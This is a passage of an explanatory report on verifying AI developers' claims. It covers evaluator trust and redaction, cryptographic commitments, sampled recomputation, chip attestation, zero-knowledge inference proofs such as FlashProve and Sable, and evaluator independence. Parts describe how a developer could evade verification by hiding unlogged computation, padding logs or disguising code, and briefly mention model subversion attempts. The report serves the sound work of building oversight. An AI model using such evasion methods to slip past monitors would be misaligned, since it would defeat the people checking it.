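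Now suppose readers see only her favourable verdict, and think there is a 10% chance that she would have given it whatever she saw. If the claim is true, the chance of a favourable verdict is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.955. If it is false, the chance is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.095, or about 0.186. The ratio falls to about 5.1. If readers put the chance that she would have given it regardless at 30%, the ratio falls to about 2.6.

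| Chance that she would report favourably whatever she saw | Likelihood ratio of her verdict | Belief, starting from 0.70 | Belief, starting from 0.30 | Ratio if the hidden evidence were conclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.96 | 0.81 | No limit |
| 10% | 5.1 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 3.3 |

The last column shows that better evidence cannot make up for doubts about the evaluator. Even if she had found proof, readers who think there is a 30% chance that her verdict is worthless should multiply their odds by no more than 3.3. A developer that wants sceptics to believe a favourable verdict may therefore gain more by publishing some of the evidence than by privately showing the evaluator more of it.

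An honest evaluator can also misread the evidence. Suppose readers are sure that she is honest but think she draws the wrong conclusion one time in five. The ratio then falls from 10 to about 3.0, slightly lower than if they thought there was a one in five chance that she would report favourably regardless of the evidence. This doubt applies to METR's November assessment, because its own team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

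METR's record gives readers some reason to think it unlikely to give a favourable verdict automatically. It criticised Anthropic's argument in May and its public wording in November, and it had not expected to find a large acceleration. But METR has also admitted that it is somewhat cautious about offending companies. It explained in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work depends on good relationships with them. For that pilot, it offered companies a "silent exit option", set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases did not make an unflattering claim. If companies can leave silently, readers cannot know whether the most worrying ones did.

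A reader who suspected METR of wanting to please Anthropic would also not know whether to adjust METR's estimate up or down. News that Anthropic is moving twice as fast alarms people who fear losing control of AI, but it might please investors, and it supports the call by Anthropic's chief executive for the whole industry to slow down.

### Ways to reduce the loss

A redaction table like METR's takes little work to produce and reveals few secrets. Evaluators could make it more useful by also stating what they would have concluded from the public evidence alone. If METR had given, for example, a figure of 1.6 based on the public evidence and 2 based on everything it saw, readers who distrusted its judgement could have used the lower number, and everyone would have known how much the hidden evidence changed the result. This would not work when the difference between the two numbers would itself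 reveal a secret.

Developers could also agree in advance to redact only narrow categories of information. A company that can redact anything non-public can wait to see the findings before deciding what is sensitive. The later terms of METR's employee-level access limit Anthropic to narrow categories, but how much this restricts redaction depends on how the categories are defined. Even a seemingly narrow category such as "training information" would cover most of the evidence in the November assessment.

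A second evaluator with the same access would help more than a longer table. Suppose readers think each of two evaluators has a 30% chance of reporting favourably regardless of the evidence, and that these chances are independent. If both see the same evidence and report favourably, the likelihood ratio rises from 2.6 with one evaluator to about 5.4 with two. The gain is smaller if the developer chose both evaluators and both hope to be invited back, because their failures are then not independent. Disagreement between the evaluators would also be useful, because readers would learn that the evidence was ambiguous.

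The drawback is that more people would know the secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, it limits details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. A second organisation would need equally strict rules, and Anthropic would have to trust it to follow them.

A small review panel could read the full report without repeating the investigation. Its members, perhaps scientists with security clearance, would say publicly whether the published version gives a fair impression of the whole and whether each redaction was necessary. They could probably read 100 pages in a few days, though examining the underlying data might take weeks. The panel would be most useful if the developer did not choose its members. Mowshowitz goes further and, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey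 Piper, wants Congress to subpoena the full report. Unlike a panel review, a subpoena doesn't require the company's consent, but few legislators could judge a dispute about algorithmic progress without expert help, and some might leak the contents.

Delayed release suits commercial secrets best, because many of them lose their value over time. Competitors may well discover for themselves within a year or two whatever made Anthropic's training more efficient in 2026. The developer and evaluator could agree in advance to publish the evidence after 18 months unless it would help someone build a weapon. They could also publish a cryptographic commitment, a digital fingerprint of the full report, so readers could later confirm that nobody had altered it.

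The field may be doubling its speed, so evidence that arrives after 18 months will come too late for many decisions. But an evaluator who knows that other experts will eventually read her evidence has more reason to be careful and honest now. If that lowered readers' estimate of the chance that her verdict is worthless from 30% to 10%, the verdict's likelihood ratio would rise from 2.6 to 5.1 on the day she published it.

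## Technical proof of what was computed

A reader who sees only an evaluator's verdict has to trust the evaluator, who often has to trust the developer's records. Some claims can be checked with less trust in either. If a developer says that a certain program, run on certain data, produced a certain result, someone else can rerun the program and compare the results, or check a mathematical proof that it ran. The outcome of either check doesn't depend on the honesty of the developer's staff.

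This helps most with claims about what computation someone ran. It helps much less with claims about what a model can do, and hardly at all with a company's promises about its own conduct.

### Fixing the records in advance

Suppose a developer says that in March it used its chips only to serve customers with a model that outsiders had already tested. If an inspector asks for the logs in April, the developer could fabricate them that morning, or alter the entries she asks about before handing them over.

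Cryptographic commitments, the fingerprints that could fix the text of an evaluator's report, can also fix a log. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits. Changing one comma in the file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. Each day the developer publishes fingerprints of its model weights, its data and its log entries, and keeps the files to itself. A competitor learns almost nothing from the fingerprints, provided the developer adds a long random number to each file before hashing it. (Otherwise someone could guess at short entries and hash the guesses until one matched.)

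A developer can publish a single fingerprint for a log of a million entries. It hashes the entries' fingerprints in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one fingerprint is left. To show later that a particular entry was in the log, the developer supplies the entry and 20 intermediate fingerprints, because 20 rounds of pairing reduce a million to one.

A developer can commit to a false log entry as easily as to a true one, but it can't change the entry after learning what the inspector wants to see.

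### Recomputing a random sample

The inspector can now test the log in four steps:

1. For every piece of work, the developer records the program, the model's fingerprint, the input, the random seed and the output, and commits to the record.
2. After the commitment, the verifier picks entries at random.
3. The developer sends the files for those entries to a cluster of computers that both sides trust, and the cluster confirms that they match the fingerprints.
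4. The cluster runs the work again and compares its result with the logged output.

Harack suggests doing the last two steps in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, so that the verifier learns whether the entries passed but doesn't see the developer's files. The verifier can keep secrets there too. For example, she may want to hide her questions about dangerous biology, because a developer that knew them could train the model to pass the test.

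If a fraction *f* of the entries is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance that she finds at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

because each check misses with probability 1 − *f*, and all *k* of them have to miss.

| Share of entries that are false | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
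| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| One in a million | 0.03% | about 3 million |

If 1% of a log's entries are false, 300 checks will probably expose at least one. An honest log is about 20 times as likely to pass all 300 checks as one with 1% false entries, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favor of honesty. If only one entry in a million is false, 300 checks will almost always miss the false entries, and the ratio is barely above 1.

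Whether random checks of the log catch a violation depends on how much computation the violation involves. Suppose each entry covers the same amount of computation. A developer that secretly trains a model on 5% of its chips has to falsify about 5% of the log, and 300 checks are almost certain to catch it. But random sampling would almost certainly miss a single conversation in which a model helped someone design a weapon, or one attempt at subversion among millions of transcripts. Sampling therefore suits rules about large projects, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months.

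Checking 300 entries out of a million adds 0.03% to the computation. Storing enough detail to repeat any entry and building the trusted cluster both cost more. Baker and colleagues list building the cluster among the tasks nobody has yet done properly.

### Getting the same answer twice

Even an honest developer may not be able to repeat a computation exactly. An ordinary computer gives 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 but 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), because it rounds after each step. AI chips add up thousands of rounded numbers at a time, in an order that can depend on how many other requests they are handling. The discrepancies are tiny, but when two possible next words are almost tied, they can make the model pick a different one. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that one changed word changes everything after it.

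If 0.1% of honest entries fail to repeat, a verifier who checks 300 of them has a 26% chance of finding at least one mismatch in an honest log. She can tolerate a few mismatches, but a dishonest developer could then falsify a small share of entries without being caught.

Researchers have tried two ways to handle the small differences in results that arise when chips add numbers in varying orders. One is to force the chips to add in a fixed order. *AViD Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's account of a May meeting, describes a prototype that Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented for getting repeatable outputs. The other is to compare results approximately. *TOPLOC*, a 2025 paper by Ong and colleagues, describes a method that stores compact fingerprints of a model's internal values, which a verifier can recompute and compare within a tolerance. The fingerprints take 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (words or pieces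 of words), and in the paper's tests the method never accepted a wrong computation or rejected a correct one. The verifier needs a copy of the model, so most customers of a company that keeps its weights secret cannot run the check.

Even when a computation is repeatable, a developer might design code and data so that the parts a verifier reruns look normal while the whole computation does something else. Baker and colleagues treat detecting such tricks as an open research problem.

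### Chips that sign for their software

Remote attestation lets a verifier check what software a machine loaded without rerunning the work. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip, and when the machine starts, it hashes the software as it loads. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that the developer can't reuse an old answer, and the chip signs that number together with the hash. The verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of a program she has already read and approved.

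A valid signature shows that a genuine chip loaded the program whose hash it signed. The signature identifies the model only if the hash also covers the weights, because a program that fetches its weights from a disk has the same hash whichever model it fetches.

Chips usually offer attestation as part of confidential computing, which encrypts programs and data so that outsiders, including the machine's operator, should not be able to read them. An evaluator can then test a secret model with secret questions. Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The parties inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one of them. He thinks they could use the method at scale today.

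*AViD Workshop 2026* is more cautious, reporting that current versions of confidential computing are usually impractical for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes. For frontier models, this is the more important assessment because testing one requires loading the same weights that the public service uses.

With confidential computing, the verifier no longer has to trust the developer about what is running, but must trust those who designed the chip, made it and managed its keys. This is probably better for an AI company's customers, since a chip-maker with many clients gains little by lying for one of them, but worse for anyone who suspects the chip-maker. Confidential computing also gives limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine, so a sensitive site would need sealed, tamper-evident enclosures.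 Harack would not rely on current versions to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China.

Attestation adds little computation compared with the cryptographic proofs below, because the chip does its ordinary work and signs a short statement. The main expense may be replacing older chips that don't support attestation. Developers have their own reasons to pay for some of these tools. Anthropic, for example, presents them in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* as a way to protect its model weights and users' data.

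### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm, without trusting the chip or seeing the weights, that a committed model produced a given output. Solberg argues that only this method gives a guarantee that rests on cryptography alone and that anyone can check at any later date.

A verifier can check a computation with less computation than repeating it would take. Running a language model mostly involves multiplying large matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying *A* by *B* the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a list *r* of 1,000 random numbers and compare *A* × (*B* × *r*) with *C* × *r*, which takes three million multiplications.

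If *C* is correct, the two sides always agree. If even one number in *C* is wrong, they almost certainly differ, because the comparison combines every entry of *C*. When the verifier draws each random number from about two billion possibilities and does the arithmetic on remainders after division by a prime of that size, a wrong *C* has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing. This check is therefore much more likely to catch a single error than a sample of 300 log entries, which will usually miss a single false one. The developer must commit to *C* before it learns *r*, just as it had to commit to its log before the verifier chose her sample.

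Real proofs chain together many similar checks and use commitments and random masks to hide the matrices. They also need exact arithmetic, so the developer has to convert its model from rounded decimals to whole numbers.

### What FlashProve proves, and at what cost

In early November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, open-source software that produces such proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the proofs take less computation than they would if it used all of them.

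A provider first commits to the model's weights, a step that takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Customers download a 6.5 MB commitment once. Each proof is 18.78 MB and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check on ordinary processors. One H100, a widely used AI chip, proves about 110 tokens a second. Help Net Security reports an overhead of about 72 times the chip time of running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

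That is a lot of computation, but the amount needed has fallen quickly. An earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's rate, proving 1,000 tokens takes about nine seconds of chip time.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of a reply, the model's top choice after a stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard. Solberg, whose Sable is a competing system, adds that FlashProve does not check the random sampling that chat services commonly use to choose words. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shortened reply. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens at once, which many ordinary conversations exceed.

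The conversion to whole numbers is a bigger practical problem. In Anthropic's tests, the converted model's top choice differed from the original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, and treating positions as independent, a 100-token reply would match at every position less than once in a thousand times. Consistent with that estimate, Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version matched the converted model's top choice at every position, even though nobody had swapped the model in those tests. A provider that wanted exact proofs would have to serve customers the converted version, and Anthropic did not measure how well that version does on standard tests of knowledge or reasoning.

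The customer also has to trust some software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the protocol is sound. But Anthropic does not promise that the published paper, the Lean version and the code that runs all agree. The two verifiers, a slow one in Lean and a fast one in C++, gave the same answer on every test proof.

The customer also has to know which model the fingerprint stands for. A dishonest provider could give customers the fingerprint of a cheap model and then prove, correctly, that the cheap model answered. An outside evaluator can help by testing the model under the same fingerprint that customers later use. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed proving the test results, so that outsiders would not have to trust a developer's published scores.

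Few providers would pay for 72 times as much computing to prove every reply, but proving a random sample may be enough. Suppose a provider commits to a million replies and customers then choose 300 at random for proof. At FlashProve's usual ratio, the proofs would take as much computing as 21,600 ordinary replies, adding about 2% to the total. By the sampling formula, a provider that had used a cheaper model for 1% of replies would have a 95% chance of being caught. The provider would still have to serve the converted model and keep within FlashProve's other limits.

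FlashProve is some way from that kind of use. Ticong notes that Anthropic labels the code an unmaintained research artifact and has not announced plans to use it in Claude. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in a post that such proofs could help with "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements".

### Competing systems

Sable covers more of each reply than FlashProve does, including the random choice of words and where the reply stops, and handles up to 16,384 tokens. Solberg reports that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. This overhead is not directly comparable to Anthropic's, because he measured against his own software and Anthropic measured against a standard package. Sable's proofs are hundreds of megabytes in size and are not zero-knowledge. An observer could reconstruct the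 model's weights from about 20,000 proofs, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public. As with FlashProve, converting the model to whole numbers changes some of its choices. On one model, the converted version chose the same top word as the original at 86.3% of positions.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to avoid conversion altogether and to prove replies from an ordinary commercial service, including the random sampling. If that holds up, it removes the largest practical obstacle. So far, the only evidence is a preprint by Song, an independent researcher, and his own tests on five models.

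Attestable, a start-up that aims to let customers verify a provider's claims rather than trust them, reports proving 53 to 77 tokens a second with another model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable raised $20 million and describes the company's benchmarks as alpha results. According to Infobae, Attestable has not published its code, so for now customers have to trust the company's own account of its results.

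Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) use lightweight checks of samples instead of full proofs, which require too much computation. This seems sensible where the worry is a provider that often cuts corners, but it would be a poor choice where a single altered reply could do serious harm.

### Proofs about training data

An outsider may care more about what a model was trained on than about which model answered. For example, a developer might say that it left papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data.

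Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check what data a model was trained on without repeating the whole training run. The developer gives the verifier the training data in the order it was used, the code, and the checkpoints saved during training. The developer also commits in advance to the random seed that sets the starting weights and the data order, so it can't search afterwards for a starting point that fits a false account of the training. The verifier retrains a few segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results. If a developer had falsified 100 of 1,000 segments, retraining 30 would give the verifier a 96% chance of catching it, using about 3% of the original compute.

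She can also test whether the model was trained on the data the developer claims, because for a short time a model does better on text it was just trained on than on similar text it was not. If the developer claims that the model was trained on a particular batch of articles between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should do unusually well on those articles. In the experiments, these checks exposed many kinds of cheating, including every attack known from earlier work. A small amount of extra data mixed into the rest is harder to detect than a wholesale substitution. The verifier also needs access to the data, or must trust a cluster that has it.

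Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove that last requirement. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a proof that a reply came from a model trained on authenticated data, without revealing the data. Such a proof does not by itself show that the model was trained on no other data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) aims at efficient proofs of the training process for language models. However, if proving training had the same relative overhead as FlashProve has for proving replies, proving a three-month run would take the same chips 18 years. Retraining a sample is much closer to practical use.

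### Computation that nobody logged

A verifier can recompute only the log entries she has. If a developer trains a second model and never logs it, every entry may still be true, so recomputing them may not reveal the second model.

One remedy is to compare the logs with how busy the chips were. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and power readings suggest that they did 80% of the work they could have done in a month. If the logs account for only 60%, someone used the equivalent of 2,000 chips for a month on something else. The developer could pad the logs with work it never did, but recomputation should expose that. It could also claim that its declared programs ran less efficiently than they did, which is harder to refute. Baker and colleagues say that estimating how efficiently a given workload could have run is an unsolved problem.

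Power readings are also imprecise. A 3% error would let the developer hide the work of 300 chips in this example, or 3,000 at a site ten times as large. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that coarse measurements leak fewer commercial secrets. An external meter is also harder for the developer to manipulate than a statement signed inside its own building.

A network tap gives more detail. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, and a device on the cables can copy this traffic for comparison with the declared work. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres, though the strongest versions need new hardware around the chips. Nobody has yet shown how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran the declared work and nothing else. The device also copies much that the developer wants to protect, so both sides would have to inspect the device.

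Mauricio Baker of the think tank RAND outlined another possibility at the workshop, using challenges to a chip's memory. If a verifier could fill nearly all of the memory with random data and confirm that the data was still there, little room would remain for a hidden model. The method is still a proposal, but it might not require replacing or refitting the hardware.

| Method | What a clean result supports | What the verifier must still trust | Overhead | Readiness in late 2026 |
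|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing a sample | Few of the logged entries are false | The trusted cluster; the completeness of the log | Small for a small sample, plus storage | Prototypes |
| Remote attestation | A genuine chip loaded an approved program | The chip's designer, maker and key management; physical security | Low compared with proofs; may need new chips | In commercial chips; impractical for the largest models |
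| Zero-knowledge proof of a reply (FlashProve) | The committed model's top choice at the positions checked | Cryptography; the checking software; the link between the fingerprint and the right model | 72 to 94 times the chip time | Research prototype |
| Retraining and memory tests | The declared data produced the checkpoints | The trusted cluster, or a verifier who sees the data | A few per cent if she retrains few segments | Research experiments |
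| Network taps | The traffic fits the declared work | The tap, and whoever analyses its data | Extra hardware and analysis | Mostly unbuilt |
| Power sensors | No large block of computation is missing | The sensors; estimates of efficiency | Extra hardware and analysis | Early research |

All of these methods work only if the verifier knows where the data centres are. Finding a secret one requires informants and intelligence agencies.

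### Six layers

Because every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, and say that a full version of each could verify compliance on its own. Three use technology: security features built into AI chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

These layers complement each other quite well. On-chip features could give the most exact account of what a chip did, but they face severe security problems if the verifier distrusts the supplier. Taps and sensors could be fitted to chips that are not themselves secure. Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology and could be used soon, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A false log might pass an automated check but still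 require a dozen engineers to keep it secret.

Several weak layers can together detect most violations. If each of six layers had only a 40% chance of detecting a violation, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 95%. But if one flaw could defeat all three technical layers, they would count as a single layer, and the chance would fall to 87%. Such overlaps are plausible. For instance, the analysis of network traffic and of sensor readings may both need a trusted cluster, so someone who compromised the cluster might defeat both.

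Extra layers also produce more false alarms. If each of the six layers independently had a 5% chance of flagging an innocent developer, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 26%. An alarm from one layer is therefore better treated as a reason to investigate further with the others than as proof of guilt.

The working paper drew on 18 expert interviews and had not been peer reviewed. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much remains to be built, and they expect people to find ways around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They also warn that verification systems could leak secrets or concentrate power, which is one reason they would apply them only to very large amounts of computing.

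### A valid proof of a dangerous computation

These methods prove which computation ran, but not whether it is safe. If a model explains to a customer how to make a poison, a cryptographic proof can establish beyond reasonable doubt that this model gave that explanation. A valid proof is no evidence that a model is safe (its likelihood ratio for that claim is 1), because an honest developer could produce the same kind of proof for a dangerous model.

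Baker and colleagues make the same distinction about rules. A verifier may confirm that a developer used less than a set amount of computation, or that a model scored below a set level on a risk test. Someone still has to show that staying under those limits prevents harm.

A proof can make other evidence more useful, though. An evaluation is weak evidence about a model that the developer has since changed. If a proof lets customers confirm that they are using the model the evaluators tested, the evaluators' findings still apply, although the proof does not correct any mistakes in them.

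Developers could use confidential computing to prove that a particular filter examined all their training data and flagged nothing. Harack writes that they could also use it to show that the data contain no dangerous knowledge, but for that, experts would have to decide what counts as dangerous and test whether the filter finds it. If the filter missed a dangerous virology paper because it was in Portuguese, the proof would still be valid even though the data contained dangerous knowledge.

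## What makes a verifier independent and competent

Technical proof still leaves much to a verifier's judgement. Anyone relying on that judgement needs to know whether the verifier would recognise a bad result, which depends on competence, and would report it, which depends largely on independence.

### Five parts of independence

Calling an evaluator "independent" says little unless it is clear what she is independent of. An outsider can check five things separately:

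- who pays her, whether in money, free services or other business
- who appoints her and who can dismiss her
- who decides what she examines and how long she has
- who can delay, edit or block her report
- where her staff worked before, what shares they hold and where they may work next

An evaluator can do well on some of these and badly on others. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it can't see Anthropic's internal records unless Anthropic gives it access. A government inspector is paid from taxes but may still hope for a better-paid job at the company she inspects. One weakness can also cancel out several strengths. For example, a developer's giving up the right to edit reports does little for their independence if the developer can still choose who writes them.

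### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that these arrangements matter comes from a two-year experiment on factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat's plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the regulator.

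On paper, the system had strong safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific degrees and had to be recertified every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plant chose and paid its auditor. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Plants that stayed in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

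The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges that never audited this class of plant repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
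4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well her readings matched these "back-checks". The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants in the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' honesty under both systems. The first two rows below come from their estimates. The other rows follow from those two, assuming that the back-checks were right and that no auditor reported a reading within the limit as a violation.

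| All pollutants, end of the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported as compliant | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a "compliant" report | 1.5 | 7 |

Under the old system, a clean report from a certified auditor was little better as evidence than the polluter's own word. The false readings clustered just below the limit. For fine particles from boilers, auditors put 73% of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where a plant looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The colleges found 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit.

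In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. The new system therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The estimate depends on a few extreme readings at plants in the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

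The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. An honest evaluation of an AI model may likewise change little if nobody will act on it.

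Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues think higher pay alone would have done little, since auditors could have taken the money without reporting more accurately. They also warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors. The results persuaded Gujarat to extend the reform statewide. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software has assigned auditors to plants at random since 2015, so that neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice.

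### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Financial auditing in the United States had a similar conflict of interest but reformed it differently. In the best-known case, which Koivula and Tlaie (2025) retell in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing its accounts. When signs of fraud appeared, they write, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse in the early 2000s wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. The case shows how much damage can follow when consulting fees corrupt an audit, though a single case can't show how often they do.

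Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services an auditor may sell to a client. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Congress also left out a requirement that companies change auditors regularly, which three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, had argued for.

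The American system therefore depends heavily on inspection. Each year the PCAOB re-examines a selection of audits at the largest firms and publishes how many were deficient, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support her opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the deficiency rates for the six largest firms.

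| Deficient audits among those inspected | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These rates do not describe all audits, because inspectors mostly pick the ones they consider risky. A deficient audit also does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. The Center represents the audit industry, and companies correct only the errors that someone finds, so the true number of wrong accounts may be higher. Even so, more than twenty years after Enron, inspectors found that firms had given opinions without enough evidence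 in a substantial share of the audits they examined.

The sudden improvement in 2025 could mean that the auditors got better or that the inspectors got more lenient. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) casts doubt on the Big Four's improvement, putting the odds that chance explains it at 1 in 14,000 and calculating that the existing trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. It also notes that the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. It suggests that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

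Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) reports that the Big Four's rate was also low in 2020, at 12%, before it rose. But the law keeps most of the inspection process secret, so the public cannot tell whether a low rate reflects better auditing or weaker inspection. The independence of those who check the auditors matters as much as the auditors' own, and the same five questions apply to both.

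### What AI evaluators get from developers

METR accepts no funding from AI companies and relies mainly on donations. In late 2026 its listed supporters included The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income came from a contract with the European AI Office. METR now also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an earlier post that it was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

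METR accepts "significant free tokens", or free use of the companies' models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. Losing these tokens, or access to a developer's unreleased models, would hurt METR much as losing a client hurts an audit firm. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that both give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Even a small effect from this incentive can change what readers see. In its pilot with several developers in early 2026, METR removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and did not mark every removal in the text.

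Donations can bias an evaluator too. A donor may own shares in an AI company or campaign against one, and an organisation that studies whether humans could lose control of AI may raise money more easily when the danger looks greater. However, a foundation that dislikes a finding cannot take away METR's access to Anthropic's offices.

According to Koivula and Tlaie, many commercial evaluators are small and so depend heavily on the developers who hire them. In most industries, a small firm can protect itself by taking on more clients. If it has ten clients of equal size and offends one, it loses a tenth of its income. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator that specialises in their models may have two or three clients and be unable to afford to lose any of them.

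A large firm depends less on any one evaluation contract, but it may have other business with the developer. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, also works with a different part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict. A critical report could make the tools harder to promote. Nothing suggests that Accenture has softened a finding, and its evaluators may have no contact with the colleagues who promote the tools, but readers should still know how much Accenture earns from each kind of work.

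Even a non-profit with no financial ties to a developer may have to accept poor working conditions. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and in the end got four days. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which evaluators disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Under the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator who turns down four days may get none, and the developer can look for someone less demanding, as Gujarat's plants did.

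### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator inside a company learns much of what she knows from employees the company can fire. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

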